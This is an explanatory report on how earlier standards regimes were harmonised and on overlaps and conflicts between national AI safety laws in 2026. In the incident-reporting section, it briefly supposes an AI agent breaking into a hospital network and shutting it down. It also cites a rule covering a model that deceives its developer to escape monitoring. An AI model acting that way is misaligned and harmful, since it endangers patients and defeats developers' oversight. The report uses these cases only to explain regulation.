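Mobile telephone systems combine software with expensive equipment, yet their regional standards converged faster than the Internet has moved to IPv6. Operators from 13 European countries agreed in 1987 to build the digital system GSM, and the first GSM network opened in Finland in 1991. The United States let operators choose their own system, and two American systems competed there with GSM. Japan had a system that no other country adopted. Phones made for one system normally did not work on another.

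The ITU had hoped for a single worldwide standard for third-generation mobile networks, but in 2000 it approved a family of five radio systems. Most GSM operators moved to one called W-CDMA, while Verizon in the United States and several Asian operators chose CDMA2000, which grew out of one of the earlier American systems. China developed a third system, and in 2009 it assigned each of its three national operators a different one of these three incompatible systems.

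For the fourth generation, the group behind W-CDMA developed LTE. The American chip company Qualcomm had a successor to CDMA2000, and Intel and others supported a rival called WiMAX. In November 2007 Verizon announced that it planned to use LTE, even though its existing network used CDMA2000. Qualcomm abandoned its design a year later. The first commercial LTE networks opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009, and within a few years operators from all the earlier families had adopted LTE. Sprint, an American operator that had already built a WiMAX network, had to build an LTE network as well.

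Operators agreed more easily at this point because they had to buy a new network anyway. Suppose a new network costs an operator 10 billion dollars if it stays with its own family of standards and 10.5 billion if it switches to another. Switching at replacement then adds half a billion dollars. Five years earlier, the operator would have had to scrap a working network and pay the full price of a new one. The cost of changing standards therefore fell sharply each time a new generation arrived, which is an exception to the claim that delay always makes conversion more expensive.

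They also had good reasons to choose the same system. A phone maker that sells one design to more operators can make it more cheaply, and customers with compatible phones can use them abroad, which brings in roaming fees. Vodafone, which owned 45 percent of Verizon's mobile business, already used the GSM family elsewhere. Once Verizon had left the CDMA2000 family, the remaining members could expect fewer phones and less new equipment, so network effects pushed them towards LTE. Qualcomm also held patents that applied to LTE, so it could concede without losing all its royalties. LTE also suited China's interests because it included a version for the kind of radio spectrum that China's own system had used.

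Operators built LTE beside the old networks and sold phones that could use both, so they did not have to disconnect existing customers. Verizon's first LTE phones made voice calls over the older network. American operators closed their third-generation networks only in 2022, and even then home alarm makers complained that many of their devices would stop working. Countries still use different radio frequencies for LTE, so a phone has to support dozens of them to work everywhere.

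A new generation of technology does not always lead countries to agree on a common standard, and digital television is an example. Viewers seldom take their sets abroad, and a broadcaster earns little from being compatible with a foreign one. Mobile operators had more to gain from a common standard because they all benefited from cheaper phones and roaming.

### Moving alone or moving together

IPv4 itself became the Internet's standard on a fixed date, 1 January 1983, when the ARPANET, the American military's research network, switched from an older protocol. The network had only a few hundred computers, and the Defense Department could cut off any that were not ready. Thaler considers a switch on a fixed date impractical or even impossible with very many independent users. In a large network, old and new standards therefore have to coexist for a time, so that each user can choose when to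 move.

Coexistence lets a change begin, but users also need a reason to move. Website owners had one as soon as a single page could show several scripts, and mobile operators had one when their networks were due for replacement. An established network with enough IPv4 addresses has almost no reason to adopt IPv6, although the software is cheap and much of the network's equipment already supports it. Like a converter, coexistence can also keep the old standard in use longer, which prolongs the costs of running both. Thaler warns that running two protocols gives attackers twice as much to attack and lets them choose the weaker one.

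## Can separate national rules and tests be merged later?

A government that checks products before people may use them has an installed base, as a railway does. Its examiners know one manual, its laboratories have equipment for one set of tests, and its laws and contracts refer to those tests by name. Countries had separate rules of this kind for computer security, medicines and company accounts, and officials in each field later tried to merge them. Computer security is the closest precedent for AI evaluation, because its examiners also probe software for weaknesses that the maker may have missed.

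### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1983 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published criteria for judging the security of computer systems, which became known as the Orange Book. Each rating, from C1 up to A1, required a fixed list of security features and evidence that they worked. Smith explains in *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* that the list was the same whatever the product was for, so a maker might have to add expensive features that its customers didn't need. Government staff did all the evaluations at first and finished about three a year in the 1980s.

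France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom then wrote their own criteria, called ITSEC, which the European Commission published in 1991. Under ITSEC, the maker wrote a document called a security target, which described what the product was meant to protect and how, and the evaluator checked the product against it. The levels, from E0 to E6, measured only how thorough the check was. Commercial laboratories did the checking, so more products could be evaluated. Canada published a third set of criteria in early 1993, combining the American and European approaches, and the United States published a draft replacement for the Orange Book at about the same time.

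Makers who sold in several countries sometimes had to have much the same product evaluated twice. Microsoft's Windows NT Version 3 received an American C2 rating in 1995 and a European E3 rating in 1996. Smith cites a maker's informal estimate of 2.5 million dollars for one American evaluation at the B1 level, and a commonly accepted figure of 1 million dollars for a roughly comparable European one. At those prices, a company that needed both would pay 3.5 million dollars.

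In June 1993 the seven organisations from six countries that were responsible for all these criteria agreed to combine them. NIST's *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from one of the two American organisations, describes how they did it. They finished a first version in January 1996, tested it on real products, revised it heavily and completed a second version in April 1998. ISO had been working on its own standard since 1990, but from 1994 it used the group's drafts. It published the result as an international standard in 1999, six years after the merger began.

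The Common Criteria kept the European idea of a security target and added the protection profile, a reusable list of requirements for a type of product. A group of banks, for example, can write a profile for the firewalls they want to buy, and any manufacturer can build to it. A separate scale, from Evaluation Assurance Level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7, measures how thorough the evaluation is. The designers tried to preserve the meaning of the old ratings so that earlier results would stay useful, and NIST described EAL2 to EAL7 as generally equivalent to the American C2 to A1. But it warned that no exact mappings existed, because evaluators arrived at the old and new ratings in different ways.

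The merger came early in these programmes. Based on Smith's yearly averages, only about 60 products had completed an evaluation by the end of 1993, compared with 242 by the end of 1999. The seven organisations that negotiated the new criteria also ran the national programmes, so they could put the criteria into use. The case therefore shows that governments can merge young testing regimes in about six years, but it is weaker evidence about regimes that have certified thousands of products.

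Even so, the old criteria stayed in use for a while. In 1999 ITSEC still accounted for 70 percent of evaluations, and the Common Criteria for fewer than one in five. Makers often had new versions of certified products evaluated, and repeating the old procedure at the same laboratory was cheaper than starting again under the new one. On average, 38 percent of each year's evaluations since 1987 had been repeats. The United States sped up the change by ending Orange Book evaluations.

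### How far governments recognised one another's certificates

A common standard does not oblige countries to accept each other's certificates, so the governments also needed a recognition agreement. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the first one in October 1998, as Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) reported. The Netherlands, which had helped to write the criteria, joined a wider arrangement in May 2000, along with Australia, New Zealand and five other European countries.

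That agreement, Common Criteria Portal's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), covers EAL1 to EAL4. Members may issue certificates or only accept them. Before a country can issue its own, existing members must watch its certifiers handle a real case and unanimously agree to admit it. Members plan to reassess each certification body at least every five years. Any government may refuse a certificate for a system that handles classified information. The arrangement creates no legal rights or duties, and a member that disagrees with a certificate can ultimately decline to recognise it.

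These limits made the arrangement easy to sign, because no parliament had to give up control over its most sensitive systems. The limits also meant that makers could rely on recognition only as long as governments kept trusting one another's certifiers.

Recognition also encouraged makers to look for a cheap or lenient evaluator. In late 1999 American laboratories quoted two to three times the British price for the same kind of evaluation, and Smith found that makers went where costs were lowest. Since 1996 fewer than a quarter of evaluations had taken place in the United States, although American companies arguably dominated the market. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quotes Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that makers were negotiating with evaluators and going to a second one when the first refused what they wanted. Buyers could not easily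 check the results, because evaluators worked with secret source code.

### Certificates and security

Critics also doubted that a certificate meant much. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said of the lower levels, "You are testing the paperwork." Evaluators at those levels concentrated on the maker's documents and development process. Of the 186 products on the American list in 2007, all but five were certified at EAL4 or below. A certificate also covers only what the maker claims. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against a profile that assumed users were not hostile, so its certificate offered limited assurance for computers connected to the Internet.

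The evaluations were also slow. According to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006), government buyers often found that only older versions of a product were certified. They then had to choose between a certified version with known faults and an updated version that nobody had evaluated.

Some of these critics had an interest in the matter. Symantec, whose certification director said the company was "just going through the motions", was paying for evaluations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, gave a more balanced account in *Information Assurance* (2006). Fifteen of the 18 federal agencies that answered its question said they had benefited from evaluated products. The office also found that evaluations could uncover flaws that makers then fixed, and that recognition gave agencies more products to choose from. But the American programme had no measure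 of its own effectiveness, so neither its defenders nor its critics could show whether certified products were safer.

Countries can therefore agree on a common test without knowing whether it is any good. The merger may even have made improvements harder, since every member had to agree to any change to the recognition arrangement.

### Less recognition, and a separate European scheme

The members eventually decided that certificates from different countries were not comparable enough. In its *Vision Statement*, the Common Criteria Management Committee proposed that groups of experts write shared protection profiles with supporting documents, to make results comparable and reproducible. For example, a shared profile can specify which tests a laboratory must run on a firewall, leaving less to the evaluator's judgement. The American certification programme, NIAP (2023), says testing against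 profiles is also quicker, cheaper and more predictable.

In 2014, sixteen years after the first agreement, governments adopted a new arrangement under which they accepted less of one another's work, even though they had a common standard. Members recognise certificates based on the shared profiles, but recognise others only up to EAL2, so a product evaluated at EAL4 without a shared profile is treated abroad as if it had reached EAL2. If this rule had applied to the American list in 2007, 86 of the 186 products would have lost part of their recognition unless a shared profile covered them.

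Membership continued to grow, and Cyprus became the 36th participant in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Most of the recent members accept certificates but do not issue them. The United Kingdom, one of the founders, stopped issuing them in 2019 because it thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security and few British developers wanted it.

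China and Russia have adopted national versions of the ISO standard but have stayed outside the arrangement. A shared text was not enough to make these governments trust each other's examiners. From 2010 China required its own certificates for several kinds of security product sold to the government, and foreign makers feared they would have to reveal source code to get them.

Several European governments had long recognised one another's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards. The EU turned this cooperation into a single scheme, the EUCC, through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). The EUCC has applied since February 2025 and replaces the national schemes for the products it covers. Those schemes could no longer issue new certificates from the start of March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by atsec, a company that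 tests and certifies products. The EU could close them by law, a power that members of the worldwide arrangement do not have over one another.

The European scheme still uses the Common Criteria, but it sets new conditions for recognising certificates from countries outside the EU. For its certificates to be recognised under the scheme, such a country must conclude an agreement with the EU and have an independent public authority with powers to investigate and punish. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that full mutual recognition does not yet exist. For now, members of the worldwide arrangement accept European certificates from public certification bodies as before, and accept those from private bodies if a public authority has overseen each certificate. EU countries that belong to the arrangement still accept certificates issued under it.

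### Medicines

Governments regulated medicines separately for decades before they tried to merge their rules. In the early 1960s thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and many countries responded by demanding more proof of safety. By the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a medicine in America, Europe and Japan had to repeat many long and expensive tests.

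The regulators and drug industry associations of those three markets founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) at a meeting in Brussels in April 1990, according to LIMSWiki's *International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use*. The European Community had already begun to harmonise its members' rules, and Pharmaceutical Technology reports that its success persuaded the founders that harmonisation was feasible. *ICH*, by the German medicines regulator BfArM, gives the aim as eliminating differences between the three markets' technical requirements for developing drugs.

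Experts from the regulators and the companies draft each guideline together. The regulators then consult people in their jurisdictions, agree on a final text and put it into effect under their own laws. By 2016 they had produced more than 80 guidelines, according to *ICH Looks to Global Expansion* (Brennan, 2016). The organisation became a legal entity under Swiss law in October 2015 (ICH, 2021) and has since admitted regulators from many other countries, including China's in 2017.

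One of the ICH's main results is a common application format, agreed in 2000. It has five modules. The first holds each country's own forms and proposed labels. The other four contain the summaries, the manufacturing data, the laboratory and animal studies, and the trials in people. These four are organised the same way everywhere, so a company can write most of its application once. The ICH also maintains MedDRA, a medical dictionary with a code for each term. If doctors in Osaka and Boston describe the same side effect in different words, companies and regulators can record it under one code.

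The guidelines also cover how to run clinical trials, including how to obtain patients' consent, keep records and check the data. Regulators can rely on a foreign trial more easily if it followed rules they know. But people in different countries may respond differently to a drug because of their genes, diet or medical care. A 1998 guideline deals with this through "bridging" studies. If a company has tested a drug on 3,000 Americans, for example, Japan's regulator may ask for a trial with a few hundred Japanese patients to see whether the same dose has a similar effect. If it does, the company need not repeat the large trial.

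### What the ICH left to each country

Each regulator still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine, as it does under the EU-US agreement on factory inspections. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although only one of its two main trials had shown a benefit. That December the European Medicines Agency recommended refusing it, and Japanese experts asked for more data. The regulators reviewed the same trials but disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept.

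Such disagreements are uncommon. Staff of the American and European agencies compared their decisions on new medicines from 2014 to 2016 and found that more than nine in ten matched. Regulators with common methods and similar aims can usually reach the same decision without committing to do so. However, the comparison cannot rule out that the two agencies would have agreed nearly as often without the ICH.

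The effect on cost and delay is also difficult to measure. In the United States, the typical time to approve a new drug fell from about two years to about one during the 1990s, but in 1992 Congress had let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. The total cost of developing a drug kept rising. The savings on particular tests are easier to see. For instance, the founders agreed that six months was long enough for a long-term toxicity study in rats, where some regulators had asked for twelve. This saved six months of dosing and removed a reason to run two studies of different lengths.

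Some countries had to change a lot. Japan replaced its rules on clinical trials in 1997 to match the new guideline, which required stricter consent and record keeping. Many hospitals were not ready, and the number of new trials in Japan fell sharply for several years while companies ran more of them abroad. A common standard can cause the most disruption in the country whose practice is furthest from it.

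### Company accounts

Accounting rules determine, for example, when a company may count a sale as income and what value it puts on a factory. Differences between national rules can turn a profit into a loss. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it reported a profit of 615 million marks for that year under German rules and a loss of 1.8 billion under American ones.

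The American rules come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces. The International Accounting Standards Board, in London, writes a rival set for use in many countries. In 2002 the two boards met in Norwalk, Connecticut, and promised to make their standards compatible as soon as practicable. That year the EU also decided that its listed companies would use the international rules in their group accounts from 2005.

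The boards first removed many small differences and then wrote some new standards together. They agreed on most of the rules for company takeovers, payment in shares and measuring fair value, which is roughly the price an asset would sell for in the market. Their largest joint success was a standard on revenue, published in 2014 with nearly identical wording in both sets of rules. Under it, a telephone company that sells a "free" handset with a two-year contract must treat part of the monthly fees as payment for the handset, and record that part as revenue when the customer receives the handset.

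The two boards had less success with leases, loans and insurance. Both now require companies to show most leases as debts or other liabilities, but their rules spread the expense differently over the years of the lease. They also chose different ways for banks to estimate future losses on loans, and they gave up trying to write a common standard for insurance.

### Why the United States did not adopt the international rules

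For a few years it looked as though the United States might go further and adopt the international rules. In 2007 the SEC allowed foreign companies to use them in American filings without the costly reconciliation that Daimler-Benz had needed. In 2008 it published a plan that could have required American companies to use them from 2014. But in 2012 its staff issued a final report without recommending adoption, and the SEC never decided whether to adopt them.

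Cost was one reason. The SEC had estimated that about 110 large companies eligible to change early would each spend around $32 million on the transition, or $3.5 billion in all. A multinational with subsidiaries in thirty countries might recover this by keeping one set of books, but a chain of shops in Ohio would pay to retrain its accountants and gain very little.

Tax law was another obstacle. American companies are allowed to calculate their profit as if they had sold their newest inventory first, a method the international rules forbid. If an oil company buys one barrel at 50 dollars and a later one at 80, then sells one for 100, its profit is 20 dollars if it counts the newer barrel as sold and 50 dollars if it counts the older one. At a tax rate of 21 percent, it would owe 4.20 dollars under the newest-first method instead of 10.50. The law lets a company use this method for tax only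 if it also uses it in its published accounts, so a company that adopted the international rules would lose the tax advantage unless Congress changed the law. Many other American laws, regulations and loan contracts also refer to the national accounting rules, and the SEC's staff found little support for replacing those rules outright.

The two sides also disagreed about who should control the standards. The United States would have had to share control of an international board with Europe and many smaller markets. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the international board changed its rules on bank assets within days and without public consultation, after pressure from the EU. European banks had complained that competitors using American rules had more leeway. American opponents of adoption could then argue that the international board was open to political pressure, though Congress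 put similar pressure on the American board a few months later.

The SEC's concession of 2007 may also have reduced the pressure for a common standard. It spared foreign companies the cost of reconciling their accounts, which left investors who compare companies across borders as the main beneficiaries of a common standard. One would expect this from Farrell and Saloner's work on converters. But the SEC might not have considered adopting the international rules at all if it had not first learned to trust accounts prepared under them.

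Domestic companies in the United States still use American rules in 2026, while more than 140 other jurisdictions require the international ones for most listed companies. The boards still talk but no longer have a programme to converge their rules, and in 2024 they issued separate new standards on how companies report expenses. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency might have to review the 2007 concession, which can be withdrawn, if the international board did not have stable funding.

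### The three cases compared

| | Computer security | Medicines | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated | Seven agencies from six countries | Three regulators and three industry associations at first | Two boards |
| Who paid to convert | Agencies, and makers as products came up for evaluation | Regulators, and companies as they developed new drugs | Companies, many of which would gain little |
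| Did regulators trust foreign evidence? | Up to a level, later a lower one | Often, after reviewing it themselves | Yes, for foreign companies from 2007 |
| Did law have to change? | Very little, outside the EU | In some places, including Japan | Yes, or many companies would have lost a tax advantage |
| Result | Common criteria, limited recognition | Common methods and format, national approval | Some common standards, two sets of rules |

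The number of people who had to convert without gaining explains the results better than the number of negotiators. Drug companies and makers of security products paid for evaluations anyway and expected the merger to save them money. Most American companies with little foreign business could not expect such savings from a merger of accounting standards. Accounting made the least progress, even though only two boards were negotiating, fewer than in either of the other cases.

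Trust does not explain everything either. Computer security regulators had common criteria but came to trust one another's certificates less. The SEC accepted foreign accounts but kept its own rules for domestic companies. A country that already accepts foreign evidence may see less reason to change its own rules.

### Procedures cost less to change than laws

An agency can usually change a procedure for new cases and leave old ones alone. When the United States ended Orange Book evaluations, makers could keep selling their certified products and met the new criteria when they introduced another product. Mobile operators similarly changed standards when they had to buy a new network anyway. Training 200 examiners for five days each, at 1,000 dollars per examiner per day, would cost an agency 1 million dollars. The SEC's estimate for only 110 companies was 3,500 times as much.

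A rule that other laws and contracts cite is harder to replace, because each of them may need its own amendment. For example, a loan contract may let a bank demand repayment if a borrower's debts exceed three times its profits, both measured under American accounting rules. If those rules change, the borrower might break this condition without borrowing any more. Banks and borrowers can renegotiate, but only one contract at a time. If tax law cites the rule, a legislature also has to be persuaded to pass a change that raises some companies' taxes.

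The need to change laws does not always prevent countries from merging their rules, however. The EU moved about 7,000 listed companies to the international accounting rules in 2005, three years after it passed the law. It had a stronger reason to act than the United States, because its members had many different sets of rules and wanted a single capital market. It could also bind all of them with one regulation. It left national rules in place for many smaller companies and for calculating tax, which avoided much of the trouble that American companies faced. Governments that want to make later agreement easier could put the details of a test in an agency's manual and only the duty to pass it in the statute, although a court or a later minister may then find the manual easier to ignore.

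### Cases that people remember

These cases are well known, which biases them towards success. An organisation that survives for thirty years has a secretariat, a website and an anniversary publication, while an attempt at harmonisation that fails in its second year may leave only the minutes of a few meetings. Suppose governments make 100 attempts and 20 succeed. If all 20 successes become well known but only 10 of the 80 failures do, two-thirds of the well-known cases will be successes, even though only one in five attempts succeeded. The accounting project is well known partly because it was so large.

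In the early 1990s, regulators from the United States, Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia set up a task force, with industry taking part, to harmonise their rules for medical devices, much as the ICH was doing for medicines. Its many guidelines had less effect on national practice than the ICH's did, and a new forum replaced the task force in 2012. A revised FDA rule that largely adopts the international standard for device makers' quality systems took effect only in February 2026.

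## How incompatible are national AI safety rules in 2026?

Two AI laws may impose the same duty, as when two governments each require a public summary of a model's training data. They may also impose different duties that a developer can meet together, such as sending a report to one office within three days and to another within fifteen. Duplicate and differing duties both cost money, but a developer can still comply with them. If the laws contradict each other, a developer who obeys one breaks the other.

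Where the rules for advanced AI models differ in late 2026, a developer can usually comply with all of them. Contradictions are less common and mainly concern political content and governments' power to demand information.

### The rules so far

The EU's AI Act has the broadest set of duties. Since August 2025, companies that newly release general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties since August 2026. Most leading American developers signed the voluntary code of practice on these duties, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

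European companies still lack most of the harmonised standards, the technical documents that were supposed to explain how to follow the EU's AI law. The Commission requested them in 2023, mainly for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and medical devices, and the European standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

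The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have written their own. California's law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model at release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has laws on particular uses, which bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and companies from offering AI as a therapist.

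At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

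China regulates AI through separate measures instead of one law. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the authorities. A mandatory national standard, in force since September 2025, specifies how to label AI-generated text, pictures and sound. Another standard sets out security tests for generative AI. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when they review filings, so a company that ignores it is unlikely to get its product approved.

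South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines. It covers labelling, high-impact uses and the safety of very large models. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but it has no penalties for those that don't.

### One model under six sets of rules

Several of these laws identify the most advanced models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 250 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations.

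| Rules | Do they cover this model? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | More than 10^25 operations |
| California's frontier law | No | More than 10^26 operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | More than 10^26 operations |
| South Korea's safety duties for large models | No | At least 10^26 operations |
| China's generative AI rules | If the developer offers it to the public in China | Public use |
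| Japan's AI law | Yes, without penalties | General duty to cooperate |

The model used three times the computing set as the European threshold, but less than a third of the amount needed to reach the other three. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Other laws may still apply. California, for instance, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, whatever the model's size. A developer could write one document that satisfies both this law and the similar European duty.

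Despite these differences, the laws do not conflict, because none forbids safety work that another requires. A company that treats every model above 10^25 operations as if all the frontier laws covered it will not miss any model above a law's threshold. It will also do some unnecessary work, which a company that sells only in the United States has no reason to do.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no known model had reached. Two months later, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25, which was low enough to cover GPT-4, then the leading model, according to outside estimates of its training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California, New York and South Korea have since adopted its number, so their thresholds match one another but not the EU's. Lawmakers who needed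 a threshold used an existing one, much as locomotive buyers adopted Stephenson's gauge.

The laws also count operations differently, so even if they set the same threshold, a model could exceed it under one law but not the other. The Commission's guidelines include the computing used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition mentions training, fine-tuning and other later changes to a model, but not synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 2 × 10^25 to generate data. The European method gives a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which would exceed even California's threshold. If California counts only the training, the model falls below that threshold.

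### One incident and four deadlines

The time a developer has to report an incident also varies:

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
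| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| China's rules on cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours for most network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure, if the incident is severe enough |

Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027 that one of its AI agents has broken into a hospital network and shut it down, putting patients at risk. In California, it must alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. the next day. Its European report is due on 3 March, its New York report on 4 March and its full Californian report on 16 March. If the Chinese rules also apply, the first report is due by 1 p.m. on 1 March. A company that notifies every authority within four hours will meet all these deadlines.

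To comply everywhere, a developer has to apply the broadest definition of an incident as well as the shortest deadline, because the laws define incidents differently. If thieves copy a model's weights (the files that contain its parameters) and nobody is hurt, the European code requires a report within five days, but California counts the theft only if it leads to death or injury. California also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if no harm has followed, while the European definition generally requires some harm.

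Each report also goes to a different office, and the European code requires updates and a final report after the first one. A shared form could remove much of this duplicate work. California already has a similar provision for federal rules. Its emergency services office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that commits to following that rule then counts as complying with California's. This could save developers work without changing the state's definitions.

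### Where the rules contradict one another

China's standard for generative AI lists 31 kinds of risk, from inciting people to overthrow the state to infringing copyright. A provider must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those used in the test. The provider must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those used in the test.

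In the United States, an order Trump signed in July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that they repeated what it called inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. An answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could therefore pass one government's test and fail the other's.

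A company can often avoid this contradiction by giving users in different countries different versions, for example by filtering answers in China but not elsewhere. This works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot vary a model's answers by country after users have copied it. A model trained to avoid certain subjects will avoid them everywhere unless users retrain it.

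Demands for information are a more serious problem. The European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and give access to the model. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies data stored in China without official permission. If the Commission counts as such a body, a developer in Hangzhou with its test records on Chinese servers may have to break one law or the other. The EU can fine the developer up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The largest Chinese fine for an unauthorised transfer is 5 million yuan, or about 600,000 euros, but the authorities can also suspend the company's business. Beijing could remove the conflict by approving the request, but a Chinese developer's ability to comply in Europe would then depend on relations between China and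 the EU, which a crosswalk cannot fix.

These contradictions seldom affect American companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. This is permanent separation, the possible end state furthest from harmonisation. Trade restrictions and commercial choices explain it just as well as AI safety rules do.

### A shared management standard

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is the nearest thing to a common standard for AI. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how managers check that the system works. Independent auditors can certify companies against it. China has adopted it unchanged as a national standard, so Chinese and German companies can follow the same procedures.

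ISO/IEC 42001 has not given countries the same legal duties. The EU decided that the standard would not be enough for its purposes, and European committees are writing a separate quality management standard. The main reason is that the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the international standard is largely about how an organisation manages risks to its own objectives. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will have done some of the work for the European standard, but it will not be presumed to comply with the Act.

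The international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, also contains no compute threshold, dangerous-capability test or limit on acceptable risk. Two companies could both hold certificates even if one releases a model that the other would consider too dangerous to release. Countries found it relatively easy to agree on the standard partly because it leaves such decisions to others.

### Measuring overlap and writing crosswalks

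The proportion of national requirements that already match depends on how one counts. Suppose one law contains 20 duties, another contains 30, and 15 appear in both. The overlap is 75 percent of the first law, 50 percent of the second and 43 percent of the 35 distinct duties. None of these figures shows whether the remaining duties contradict each other, and one contradiction may matter more to a developer than all 15 matches.

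The studies so far mostly describe overlap instead of measuring it. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and finds that many may overlap, that concepts such as fairness are difficult to turn into requirements, and that having to choose among standards can paralyse companies. But a large number of standards does not by itself make systems incompatible. Laptops work even though a single one can involve more than 250 technical standards, according to an earlier count that Schiff cites.

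In *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*, Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025) compared rules for self-driving vehicles, education and international data transfers in China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. They wrote the report for the United Nations University with funding from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. They warn that countries can use the same words to mean different things, since "privacy" and "security" have no universally accepted definitions. A crosswalk that matches requirements by wording would miss these differences.

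NIST has published crosswalks between its risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and has worked with Singapore and Japan on mappings to their guidelines. Mapping each country's rules to a shared hub would take fewer crosswalks than mapping every pair of countries separately. Schiff also recommends crosswalks, as well as documents that can be revised quickly and closer coordination between standards bodies.

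Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to go further and make the information machine-readable. Each AI system would carry a file, which they compare to a nutrition label, with standard fields for bias, energy use and the origin of its training data. A regulator's software could then extract the fields its own law requires. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. It spread without a treaty because the US government began to require it from suppliers. A large buyer can create a standard without first persuading other countries to adopt it.

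Reports that share a file format may still contain results that can't be compared. Wasi and colleagues would require each developer to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, but would let it choose the measures. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men who apply for a job are qualified, and a hiring program selects exactly those 70 people. The program is perfectly fair by a measure that compares how it treats equally qualified people. But a measure that compares overall selection rates would show that women are selected at 75 percent of the rate for men, below the 80 percent that American regulators often use as a warning sign. Two companies selling this program could therefore publish very different results by choosing different measures.

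Their three main fields also leave out most of what the frontier laws cover, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics "do not harmonize legal thresholds" and note that a model may behave differently on requests that nobody tried during certification. The proposal would reduce duplicate paperwork, but each government would still have to decide which results to accept.

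### China's approach to standards

China adopts some international standards, writes its own where the state wants control, and tries to get Chinese proposals accepted abroad. A national plan from 2021 called for converting more than 85 percent of relevant international standards into Chinese ones. In 2024 the industry ministry set targets for China to write more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and to take part in more than 20 international ones.

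The Chinese government directs standards work more closely than Washington does, although Chinese companies write much of the text. From about 2019, these companies also submitted draft standards for facial recognition to the ITU. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards because they lack the money to write their own, so a Chinese design that becomes an ITU standard can open many markets at once. The organisation that China launched in July 2026 gives it another place to promote its proposals.

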